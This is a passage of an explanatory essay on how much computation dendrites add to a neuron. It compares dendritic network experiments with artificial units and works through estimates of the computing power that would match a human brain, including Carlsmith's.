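Each branch is an ordinary artificial unit, but the neuron passes on only the sum of its branches' outputs. If each neuron has K branches, a layer of D neurons that feeds another layer of the same size has K·D² weights, so keeping the number of weights fixed means dividing the number of neurons by √K. With 16 branches per neuron, the network has a quarter as many neurons as a network of ordinary units, and each neuron has four times as many weights.

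On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, the networks with 4 or 16 branches per neuron performed about as well as the original. The network with 64 branches per neuron and an eighth as many neurons as the original did worse. The pattern was the same after the researchers removed 85 percent of the weights. They concluded that dendritic nonlinearity adds little learning capacity for a given number of parameters, and that the gains in earlier studies probably came from sparse wiring. In this test, a neuron with 16 branches could replace about four artificial units, but it had as many weights as the four combined.

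The branched neurons did reduce the number of signals that one layer must send to the next. This matters because moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A brain that sent fewer signals would also need fewer axons, which supports the argument from energy and volume that Chavlis and Poirazi made in 2021.

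### Deeper trees and a larger network

Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, varied the shape of the dendritic tree while keeping the number of synapses and trainable parameters fixed. Every neuron had 120 dendritic compartments, arranged in one, two, three or four levels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adding levels slightly lowered accuracy. Dividing a limited number of synapses among compartments helped compared with placing them all at the soma, but mainly in small groups of neurons. Giving each branch a local part of the image also helped.

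Separate compartments reduced accuracy when the images were very noisy. Spreading the same 6,000 synapses over two compartments instead of 120 raised accuracy on noisy images by 13.9 percentage points in one version of the network, because averaging many inputs before the nonlinearity cancels some of the noise. Chavlis and Poirazi had found that dendritic networks coped better with noise, but they used a score that is also higher for networks with fewer parameters.

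Safaai and colleagues also compared two ways for a branch to combine its inputs. In the additive version, it computes E − I + C, where E and I are the local excitation and inhibition and C is the input from branches farther out. In the shunting version, inhibition divides the signal, as it does when it opens a leak in a real dendrite:

u = (E + C) / (1 + E + I + G)

G is the total strength of the connections from the outer branches. The shunting and additive networks reached similar accuracy on clean images. When the researchers replaced the output of every outermost branch with its average, the shunting network's accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points and the additive network's by 1.2. A network can therefore have a dendritic tree that contributes almost nothing to its answers.

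Their largest test replaced two fully connected layers of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with 4,096 dendritic neurons and 820 inhibitory ones. After training, the replacement had about 1.4 million parameters, down from roughly 54.5 million in the original layers. The resulting network was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a conventional sparse network of about the same final size. But it was less accurate than the original AlexNet, and conventional layers did about as well as the dendritic ones when the researchers pruned them to a similar size and retrained them. Training also selected the dendritic layers' connections from a much larger set, so the reduction in parameters applied only to the finished network.

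Larger dendritic trees dilute the effect of each synapse. *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks* (2021) applies a similar principle to artificial units by scaling each unit's weights according to how many inputs it has. The paper reports a significant improvement in learning from this method, which adds no nonlinear branches.

### Gates, attention and language models

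Most of these studies compare dendrites with units that compute a plain weighted sum, but current networks also multiply signals together. Many language models contain gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by a function of another:

y = (a·x) · f(b·x)

A single gated unit can solve XOR by multiplying its inputs. Its output is x₁x₂ if f leaves its input unchanged, a selects x₁ and b selects x₂. The unit's second sum can also amplify or silence the first, much as apical input changes a pyramidal neuron's response to basal input.

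Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind most language models, goes further by making the weights depend on the input. For each word, the network multiplies vectors that represent the word and its context to calculate how relevant every other word is, then uses the results as weights in a sum. A transformer has this flexibility throughout, even though a single artificial unit lacks it. Comparing a dendritic neuron with a plain unit therefore overstates what dendrites could add to a current model, although a fair comparison must also count the extra parameters and operations that gates and attention need.

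Transformers also contain feedforward blocks that can do what the branched neurons of Wu, Zhao and colleagues do. An ordinary feedforward block computes W₂σ(W₁x). It expands its input into a larger set of hidden units, often four times as many, and combines them with a second set of weights. A layer of neurons with four branches each is the special case in which every hidden unit feeds one fixed output with a weight of 1. This layer has half as many weights, but it cannot learn to combine the branches in any other way.

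The argument that dendrites provide a benefit that larger networks cannot match comes from learning several tasks. In *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022), Iyer and colleagues gave each unit dendritic segments that respond to the context, such as the current task, and scale the unit's output accordingly. Only a minority of units are active at once. On a set of robot-control tasks, this network far outperformed standard networks with 500,000 and 1.7 million more parameters. *Avoiding Catastrophe* concludes that a larger standard network cannot approximate one with dendrites. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a standard network trained in the same way did not learn the tasks, because training on one task interfered with another. The scaling is also a form of gating, so networks with other kinds of context-dependent gates would be a closer comparison.

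Dendritic units can also be compared with the mixture of experts, a design used in large language models that sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks and combines their outputs. Wu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that dendritic units might do this with less communication, because the branches of one unit sit close together while experts may be on different machines. They have not tested the idea. In their transformer experiment, they replaced the feedforward layers of a speech recogniser and got results similar to those for images, with no clear gain in capacity. No well-controlled comparison appears to have shown that a dendritic design improves a large language model.

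## Is a neuron worth only a few artificial neurons?

If dendrites add little to an artificial network with a fixed number of parameters, one biological neuron may be worth only a few artificial units. The case for this view rests on three claims:

- A branched neuron is a small network in the shape of a tree, which needs hardly more arithmetic than a single weighted sum.
- Much of what makes a neuron hard to imitate has nothing to do with its useful function.
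- Networks of plain units can perform the useful functions too, if they have enough units.

These claims mostly appear separately. The fullest published discussion is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith credits the argument about trees to Dario Amodei, who was a technical advisor to the organisation and now heads the AI company Anthropic. The claim about useful function came up in the forum discussion of St Jules's post on the figure of 1,000 artificial neurons.

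### A tree adds units but little arithmetic

The argument about trees starts from the two-layer model and its extensions. Jones (2022) writes that researchers generally see dendrites as a multi-layer, tree-structured artificial network.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses spread evenly over 40 branches. Each branch forms a weighted sum of its 250 inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and the soma does the same with the 40 results, so the neuron is equivalent to 41 artificial units. The branches need 40 × 250 = 10,000 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), and the soma needs 40 more. This is only 0.4 percent more than the 10,000 multiply-adds needed by a single artificial unit with 10,000 inputs.

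Each processor in this example handles only a fortieth of the input, whereas a unit in an ordinary network usually receives every output of the layer below, so forty-one units is less than it sounds. The example still fits Scientific American's report that a neuron might house many "processors".

Branching at most doubles the number of multiply-adds, for any number of branches and layers, if every node combines at least two signals into one. Each node then reduces the number of signals by at least one, so a tree that combines N inputs into one signal has at most N − 1 nodes. Every input, and every node except the last, has one connection leading towards the soma, and each connection takes one multiply-add. The tree therefore has at most N + (N − 2) = 2N − 2 connections, compared with N for a single unit.

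This limit would not apply to a node that receives only one signal, but such a node would add nothing. Applying two functions to a signal one after the other is the same as applying a single, more complicated function, so the node can merge with its neighbour.

The nonlinear functions also take some arithmetic. Carlsmith allows one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 operations, and a neuron that divides the same inputs among ten subunits needs 1,120, or 11 percent more. A neuron with as many subunits as inputs would need about 12 times as many operations as the point neuron. Carlsmith notes that ten operations is far too many for a simple function such as a ReLU. At one operation per function, the neuron with 1,000 subunits would need only about three times as much arithmetic as the point neuron.

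Real neurons probably need far fewer subunits than that. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, recalled that Bartlett Mel had estimated around five per neuron, and voltage imaging in CA1 showed only two or three compartments. The two-layer formula of Poirazi, Brannon and Mel explained 94 percent of the variance in their simulated neuron's firing rate, but a single-layer formula explained 82 percent. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a simulated cortical pyramidal neuron with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up all its inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the total.

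### What the tree leaves out

The limit of 2N − 2 applies to synapses, and several synapses may carry the same signal. Jones and Kording point out that artificial networks depend on dense connections, which send each input to every unit in a layer. A neuron can do something similar if one axon contacts several of its branches. If the 10,000 synapses came from 2,500 axons with four contacts each, a single artificial unit would need only 2,500 weights, because one stronger connection can replace four contacts. The neuron with 40 branches would still need 10,040 multiply-adds, about four times as many.

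How often each part of the neuron must be updated makes a bigger difference. The comparison so far assumes that a computer recalculates every synapse whenever it updates the neuron. Most synapses are silent in any given millisecond, so a more efficient program would calculate a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives. The branches may still need regular updates, because their voltages keep changing between spikes. Carlsmith warns that 100 or 1,000 extra nonlinear functions per neuron could then multiply the number of operations by 100 or 1,000.

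The neuron with 40 branches shows how this happens. Suppose each synapse receives one spike a second and the soma updates every millisecond. With Carlsmith's prices, each branch adds 11 operations per update:

| Method | Point neuron, operations per second | Neuron with 40 branches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate all synapses and branches every millisecond | 10.01 million | 10.45 million | 1.04 |
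| Calculate synapses only when spikes arrive; update branches every millisecond | 20,000 | 460,000 | 23 |
| Calculate synapses only when spikes arrive; update branches every 10 milliseconds | 20,000 | 64,000 | 3.2 |

The branches require the same amount of computation in the first two rows, but account for a much larger share of the total once the program skips silent synapses. The method in the third row might be accurate enough for NMDA spikes, which last at least 50 milliseconds, but it would miss the timing of sodium spikes. Paul Christiano, another of the organisation's technical advisors, suggested that a program could also reduce computation at the soma by collecting the inputs from several time steps and then calculating the output spikes for the whole period.

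A simple tree also has no memory, but Spieler and colleagues needed at least ten memory units to copy the rat layer 5 neuron. Signals in the tree travel only towards the soma, whereas output spikes in real neurons also travel back into the branches. Carlsmith accepts that such feedback complicates the argument, but notes that the tree shape still limits how much the branches can communicate with one another. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist he interviewed, was sceptical of the argument.

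The tree shape limits the number of connections but not the number of operations at each node, which can be large. The biophysical model of the rat neuron easily satisfies the limit because its 639 compartments form a tree. According to an estimate by Eugene Izhikevich that Carlsmith uses, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic model of the ion channels behind a spike, takes about 1.2 million operations per second for a single compartment. At that rate, 639 compartments would take about 770 million operations per second, while Izhikevich's own simplified model of a whole neuron takes 13,000.

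Amodei's argument therefore works only if a function that takes little compute can replace most of the chemistry at each node. This assumes that most of the physical detail does not matter for what the neuron does.

### Useful function and physical behaviour

In the discussion of St Jules's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared neurons with transistors. A transistor's useful function in a digital chip is to be on or off, but describing its physical behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters, even as a first approximation. Byrnes expects that a model reproducing everything a neuron does will likewise be much more complicated than one reproducing what the neuron contributes to thought. He also mentioned a model in which dendrites do little more than compute ANDs and ORs.

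Another participant pointed out that predicting exactly where a falling leaf will land takes a great deal of computation, but nobody would conclude that the leaf is a more powerful computer than a laptop. For most purposes, it is enough to know that the leaf will land somewhere near the point below it. Carlsmith makes the same point with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict.

St Jules answered that a neuron, unlike a leaf, can compute many different functions of its inputs. The two eventually agreed that the imitation result is weak evidence of computing power. If one artificial unit had been enough to copy the neuron, that would have largely settled the question. But most things in biology are hard to simulate, so it was not surprising that copying the neuron took a bigger network.

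The difficulty of imitating a neuron may be only weak evidence that its function is complex. Suppose a neuron with a complex function would always be hard to imitate, and one with a simple function would be hard to imitate 90 percent of the time. Someone who thought both kinds equally likely before the experiment would, on finding the neuron hard to imitate, raise the probability of a complex function only from 50 to about 53 percent.

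Training a neuron is a better test. Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that single neurons performing tasks thought to require very large networks would be very strong evidence. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify even handwritten digits. The training results in *What can a neuron compute* count against Christiano's doubts but do not meet Carlsmith's standard, because nobody has shown that the tasks require a very large network.

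### Circuits whose function is known

A few parts of the nervous system allow a more direct comparison, because researchers know roughly what the neurons are for. Carlsmith describes three:

- In the retina, Markus Meister used a simple model consisting of a weighted sum and a nonlinear function to predict how output neurons respond to a naturalistic film. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the real responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.9, so a much more detailed model could not have done much better.
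- In locusts, one neuron helps the animal jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and soma seem to use complicated electrical processes to carry out logarithms, additions and multiplications, which a computer can perform directly.
- In the stomachs of crabs and related animals, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces rhythms that control the muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that cells with very different properties could produce nearly the same rhythm.

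In all three cases, a model can leave out much of the physical detail and still reproduce the main function. The right replacement for a neuron may not be a standard artificial unit, however. The locust neuron multiplies two inputs, which a gated unit can do but a standard unit cannot.

These successes may not extend to the cortex. Some of the best-known dendritic events, such as those in the apical dendrites of pyramidal neurons, do not occur in the retina. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, warned Carlsmith about selection bias, because researchers cite the circuits that simple models explain. Carlsmith answers that researchers may have had more success near the senses and muscles because inputs and outputs are easier to measure there, which would not mean that cortical neurons need more complicated models.

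Even in a well-understood circuit, a simple model may reproduce only the most obvious behaviour. Eve Marder, an expert on the crustacean circuit, told Carlsmith that the circuit's biological mechanisms help it change smoothly between modes of operation. Most computational models cannot reproduce these transitions. A model tested only on a steady rhythm would seem complete even though it could not make them.

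The comparison with transistors has a similar weakness. "On" and "off" describe a transistor well because engineers design digital chips so that small variations in voltage don't change the result. Evolution doesn't have to separate a neuron's computation from its physical details in this way. If a side effect of an ion channel helps an animal survive, natural selection can preserve it. Byrnes accepts that this probably happens in microscopic worms, which have so few neurons that each may need to do several things. He thinks it matters much less for human intelligence, which relies on vast numbers of neurons in the cortex and thalamus.

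Several of Carlsmith's interviewees gave another reason to expect a simple function: neurons send out very little information. If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each receives one spike a second timed to the millisecond, it takes in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and might send out about 10. But processing a small amount of information can still take a lot of computation. Factoring a number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core. Neurons are unlikely to be solving problems of that kind, but counting bits doesn't rule it out.

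### What the success of artificial networks shows

By 2026, leading AI models could match or outperform skilled people on many tasks in mathematics, programming and writing. Their units have no dendrites, though many of the models use gates and attention. Large networks of simple components can evidently do such tasks without whatever dendrites contribute to them in the brain. Carlsmith based the same argument on the weaker systems of 2020, and added that no model with more biological detail had achieved comparable practical success.

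The choice of nonlinear function also seems to matter little. Carlsmith notes that artificial networks work with a ReLU, a sigmoid or other functions, though each has advantages. If the same is true of brains, exactly how a neuron turns inputs into spikes may matter less than whether it does so nonlinearly. Chavlis and Poirazi describe a test in which researchers gave artificial networks an activation function based on the shrinking dendritic spikes that Gidon and colleagues had found in human neurons. Accuracy improved by a small but statistically significant amount. None of the dendritic networks that Chavlis and Poirazi reviewed in 2021 was more accurate than the best conventional ones.

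This success shows that enough simple units can perform such tasks, but not how many of them replace one neuron. To calculate that ratio for proving theorems, for example, we would divide the number of artificial units a model uses by the number of neurons a mathematician uses, but nobody knows how many neurons that is.

Comparing the number of connections in brains and language models hints that dendrites don't make each synapse worth many parameters. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 100 synapses for every parameter in a trillion-parameter language model. Even if only a tenth of those synapses served the kinds of task that the model can perform, the brain would be using ten synapses for every parameter. If each synapse were worth many parameters, we might expect the brain to need fewer connections than the model. However, the brain may need extra synapses because they are noisy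 and may duplicate one another, and because people have abilities that the model lacks.

People also learn from far less data than language models do. A language model may train on trillions of words, while a person probably hears and reads no more than a few hundred million by adulthood. Dendritic learning rules could explain this difference, but so could evolved brain structures present at birth, senses other than language, or the ability to act and see the results. The difference is therefore compatible with dendrites being important in learning, but it isn't evidence that they are.

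The brain runs on about 20 watts, while one V100, a graphics processor from 2017, uses 300 watts, and large models run on many newer processors. Part of this difference comes from the electronics rather than the design of the network. A chip that simulated every dendrite of a brain would probably use more energy than one that left them out.

### Why evolution might keep dendrites anyway

Dendrites make up more than 90 percent of neuronal tissue, according to a summary that Carlsmith cites, and cells need energy to run the channels in them. Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in living animals produced spikes five times as often as somas during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. It would be surprising if evolution had kept a feature that needs so much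 tissue and energy but brings no benefit.

Later voltage recordings weaken the argument from energy, because local dendritic spikes were rare in the cortex of awake mice. They were more common in some CA1 recordings, so the energy these spikes use may vary between cells.

Dendrites can also be useful without adding much computing power. A neuron needs a large surface to hold thousands of synapses, and long thin branches provide it in a small volume. That would explain why dendrites exist, but not why they contain active channels. Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, mentioned that some of these channels might compensate for signal lost along the branch. In that case, active dendrites would make a neuron more like a point neuron.

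A third benefit is shorter wiring. In *Mitigating Communication Costs*, an earlier version of their study of dendritic units in image networks, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimated how much axon the branches could save. They began with a layer of D point neurons that each connect to D others, which gives D² synapses. If every neuron has K branches, D/√K neurons can have the same total number of synapses, but each axon must then form D√K synapses instead of D.

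The shortest branching wire that connects n randomly scattered points grows roughly in proportion to √n on a flat sheet and to n^(2/3) in a solid volume. The total length of wire is the number of axons multiplied by the length of each:

- On a sheet: (D/√K) · (D√K)^(1/2) = D^(3/2) · K^(−1/4)
- In a volume: (D/√K) · (D√K)^(2/3) = D^(5/3) · K^(−1/6)

With 16 branches per neuron, the wiring shrinks by half on a sheet and by 37 percent in a volume. Wu and colleagues also found a clear reduction when they measured the wires in simulated layers. Their calculation leaves out the thickness of the wires, and including it would probably make the reduction larger.

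The saving applies even if branches don't increase what a network can learn with a given number of synapses. Chavlis and Poirazi describe a similar result in simulations of memory. Networks with dendrites stored a memory in fewer neurons than networks of point neurons with the same number of adjustable synapses, and those neurons fired less often. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview *Smarter wiring*, a researcher who models clusters of synapses in the hippocampus also suggests that clustering lets neurons solve the same problem with fewer resources.

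Natural selection has favored dendrites, which is good evidence that they are useful to brains but weak evidence that a neuron is worth many artificial units. Halving the wiring an animal needs would give it a large advantage, but a computer program performing the same function would need just as many parameters, though it might use less energy.

### From one unit to a thousand

The estimates differ mainly because they refer to different purposes and count different things:

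| Purpose | What is counted | Value of one neuron in artificial units |
|---|---|---|
| Combine 10,000 inputs on 40 branches at one moment | Multiply-adds | 1.004 |
| The same | Units | 41 |
| Learn random patterns (Lauditi and colleagues) | Patterns learned per weight | About 1.2 |
| Recognise images, with 16 branches per neuron (Wu and colleagues) | Units replaced | About 4, with as many weights as all 4 |
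| Imitate a rat neuron to the millisecond (Spieler and colleagues) | Parameters | About 4 |
| The same | Units | About 90 |
| Imitate the same neuron with a convolutional network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | Units | About 900 |

Getting a figure near 1,000 units requires imitating the neuron to the millisecond, counting units rather than parameters, and using the convolutional network. London told Quanta Magazine that his group had tried many designs and "mostly failed", but Spieler and colleagues later found a much smaller one that worked. For useful work, the available estimates are about one to a few units when researchers count weights or multiply-adds, and up to a few dozen when they count every branch as a unit.

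The argument for a small boost depends most on the claim that a neuron's useful function is simpler than its physical behaviour. The limit on connections in a tree is a mathematical fact, but it doesn't account for memory or frequent updates. The success of artificial networks shows that simple units are enough, but not how many of them match one neuron. If every millisecond of a neuron's behaviour mattered, a replacement would need its memory and frequent updates as well as its branches, and could easily take tens of times as many operations as an efficient point neuron. If only slower or simpler features matter, most of those extra operations are unnecessary.

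This claim is also the hardest to test in the cortex. The obvious test is to replace the detailed neurons in a working model of a brain circuit with simpler ones, retrain the circuit and see whether it still does its job. Carlsmith notes that researchers often do not know what task a neuron helps to perform, so they can check whether a simpler model predicts the neuron's spikes, but not whether the model's errors would matter to the animal.

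## How do dendrites change estimates of the computing power that matches a brain?

Estimates of the computing power that would match a human brain usually count synapses and leave out dendrites. Researchers state them in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single step such as an addition or multiplication. If a neuron with dendrites did 1,000 times as much computing as these estimates allow for, they might be 1,000 times too low.

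### Counting spikes at synapses

The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that its neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. A program can represent a spike's effect on the receiving neuron with one addition, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike, to cover details such as how a synaptic current rises and fades, raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

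Many older estimates assumed much higher firing rates, often around 100 spikes per second. The brain's energy supply makes such rates very unlikely. Carlsmith cites Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts the limit at 3.1 spikes per second.

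In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil included dendrites in this formula by allowing 1,000 calculations for every spike at a synapse, to cover nonlinear interactions in dendrites. He arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper limit for simulating a person's brain. But he assumed that each of 10¹⁴ synapses could act 200 times a second. With the same allowance for dendrites and a rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the total would be 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

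### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do everything the brain can do:

| Method | How it works | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the cost of modelling the signals between cells in enough detail to reproduce the brain's abilities | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
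| Functional | Find out how much computation an artificial system needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scale up | 10¹² to 10²⁰, using the retina |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power supply by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information | 10¹⁴ or less, in one rough comparison |

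He gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which has separate estimates for signaling at synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, and for learning. The upper end of each estimate is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate for firing allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The low figure is enough to compute one ReLU every 10 milliseconds, and the high figure is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model.

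The functional method includes dendrites automatically, because it measures what a whole piece of tissue does, but its accuracy depends on comparing the tissue with a computer system that does the same job. In Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the retina-based estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second if the retina only detects edges and motion, as the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed. The estimate rises to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ if reproducing the retina takes the large artificial networks that best predict its output spikes.

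The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a single arithmetic operation can replace whatever the brain achieves with each erased bit. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not proven.

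Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Both are personal probabilities, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### What he concluded about dendrites

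This range doesn't include a separate estimate for dendrites. Carlsmith treats them as part of the firing decision and says they are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation that decision takes. Several experts expected a few extra subunits per neuron to be enough. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas thought active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as a simple sum.

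The main evidence for a high estimate was the 2020 preprint in which Beniaguev, Segev and London used a seven-layer network to imitate a simulated rat neuron. Carlsmith calculated how much computation that network needs from the size of its layers. For each millisecond of simulated time, the first layer needs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiply-adds, or about 5.7 million, and the other six need 3.4 million in total. Rounding up to 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell, which is 20,000 times the most he had allowed for a firing decision.

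He gave three reasons not to raise his estimate much on this evidence: a more thorough search might find a smaller network, the copy predicted both voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the work was new and unpublished. He took the result as a hint of hidden complexity, but weighed it against the simplicity of common dendrite models, the argument that a branching tree adds little arithmetic, and the views of experts who expected only a small increase. His best guess was that firing decisions require less than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

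*Neuron* published the original study in 2021, and Spieler and colleagues have since found a much smaller network. No one yet knows how precise a copy needs to be.

### Three totals for 100 billion neurons

If a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and each synapse receives one spike per second, modeling the synapses at one addition per spike takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Including dendrites can multiply this figure by 2, by about 40 or by 2 million, depending on how the program represents them.

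Dendrites add the least computation if the program calculates only when a spike arrives. In a two-layer neuron, each spike then requires one addition on its branch and another to update the total at the soma, for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, double the synaptic sum. Recalculating the branch's nonlinear function after every spike, at the ten operations Carlsmith assumes, would raise the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

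The program needs more computing power if it updates the branches continuously. With 40 dendritic subunits per neuron, 1,000 updates a second and ten operations per update, each neuron needs 400,000 FLOP/s and the brain needs 4 × 10¹⁶. This is 40 times the synaptic sum, but it is below the million FLOP/s per neuron at the top of the mechanistic range. Updating every branch every millisecond would therefore not by itself push the estimate for the brain above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

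The highest total comes from replacing every neuron with the convolutional network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. It has about 10 million parameters, each used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. That gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. For the smallest network of Spieler and colleagues, which has 5,329 parameters, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain, or somewhat more if it includes updating the smoothed input signals. Both networks imitate the same cell with about the same accuracy, so the choice of network alone changes the brain total by a factor of roughly 2,000.

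Multiplying either figure by 10¹¹ also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's neurons, according to Carlsmith. Most of those are tiny granule cells, which Ujfalussy and colleagues could imitate with a single linear sum. If only the roughly 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum needed the convolutional network, the total would fall from 2 × 10²¹ to 3.4 × 10²⁰.

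A participant in an online discussion of the 1,000-neuron figure reached a much lower total by mistake. They guessed that the imitating network had 100,000 parameters and allowed one operation per parameter per millisecond, which gives 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron. They then multiplied this by 10¹¹ neurons and got 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹⁹. Their parameter guess was also about 100 times too low, and they should have counted each multiply-add as two operations. Correcting all three errors gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times their total.

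### Estimates near 10²¹

In 2015, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers had used a different method to reach a similar estimate, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He compared a neuron whose dendrites produce spikes to an entire convolutional network. Carlsmith lists the estimate among those that count possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the cell. Dettmers considered it a lower limit because it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell. Divided among 86 billion neurons, it comes to 12.5 billion FLOP/s each, close to the 20 billion that the network of Beniaguev and colleagues needs.

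The agreement is weak support for either number because both depend on the design of convolutional networks. Dettmers assumed that a neuron resembles one, and Beniaguev and colleagues used one to copy a neuron.

The brain's energy supply is also evidence against totals this high. ATP molecules power most of the work cells do, and Carlsmith estimates that the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them per second. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, each molecule would have to power the equivalent of ten arithmetic operations. Christiano was very confident that the brain instead needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one operation, which would limit the requirement to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The compact imitation, at around 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is below that limit, while the convolutional one is a hundred times above it.

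Christiano's figure is a judgement about efficiency rather than a measurement. A physical process can take many operations to simulate even if it uses little energy, so the argument cannot show that an exact simulation would need few operations. But the argument does suggest that a computer could get the same useful results with far fewer operations than the convolutional networks use.

### Time steps matter more than branches

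The table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones cause the large differences between estimates. It assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 synapses each, except that both imitating networks copy a cell with only 1,278 inputs. The first four rows leave out the computation needed to update the soma.

| What the program calculates | When | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses only | When a spike arrives | 10¹⁵ |
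| Synapses on spikes, plus 40 branches | Branches every millisecond | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Synapses only | Every millisecond | 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses and 40 branches | Every millisecond | 1.04 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compact imitation of each neuron | Every millisecond | About 10¹⁸ |
| Convolutional imitation of each neuron | Every millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |

Updating every synapse each millisecond multiplies the total computation by 1,000, even if the neurons have no branches. The branches add noticeably to the total only if the program skips silent synapses.

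Simulating some parts of the brain might require shorter time steps. Carlsmith notes that neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. Updating 40 branches in every neuron at that interval would take 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But owls use this precision to locate sounds, and there is little reason to expect it throughout the brain.

The assumed firing rate can greatly change the estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain at between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, assuming 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second for each neuron. At a more realistic average of one spike per second, the estimate would be between 8.6 × 10¹³ and 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

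An estimate for the fruit fly appears to contain a similar error. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) counts synaptic events and gets 10⁹ FLOP/s, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second. To include computation inside neurons, it multiplies this by a factor that brings the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The factor must be 1.2 million, which is also the FLOP/s that a Hodgkin–Huxley model needs for one compartment. If the factor comes from that model, the paper should have multiplied it by the number of neurons instead of the number of synaptic events. With about 100,000 neurons, the result is 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Even 1,000 compartments per neuron would bring it only to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

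*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the human brain and attributes the range of estimates, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, to differences in what researchers count. According to the paper, counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding dendrites and then slower chemical processes raises the total by orders of magnitude. The table supports the claim about dendrites only if their branches need frequent updates.

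The level of detail affects the estimate even more than the time step does. Carlsmith cites a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one of the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the necessary level to lie between networks of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵. Dendrites are part of a neuron at all these levels, so the estimates differ mostly because the models include different amounts of the neuron's physics.

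### Learning adds less than it might seem

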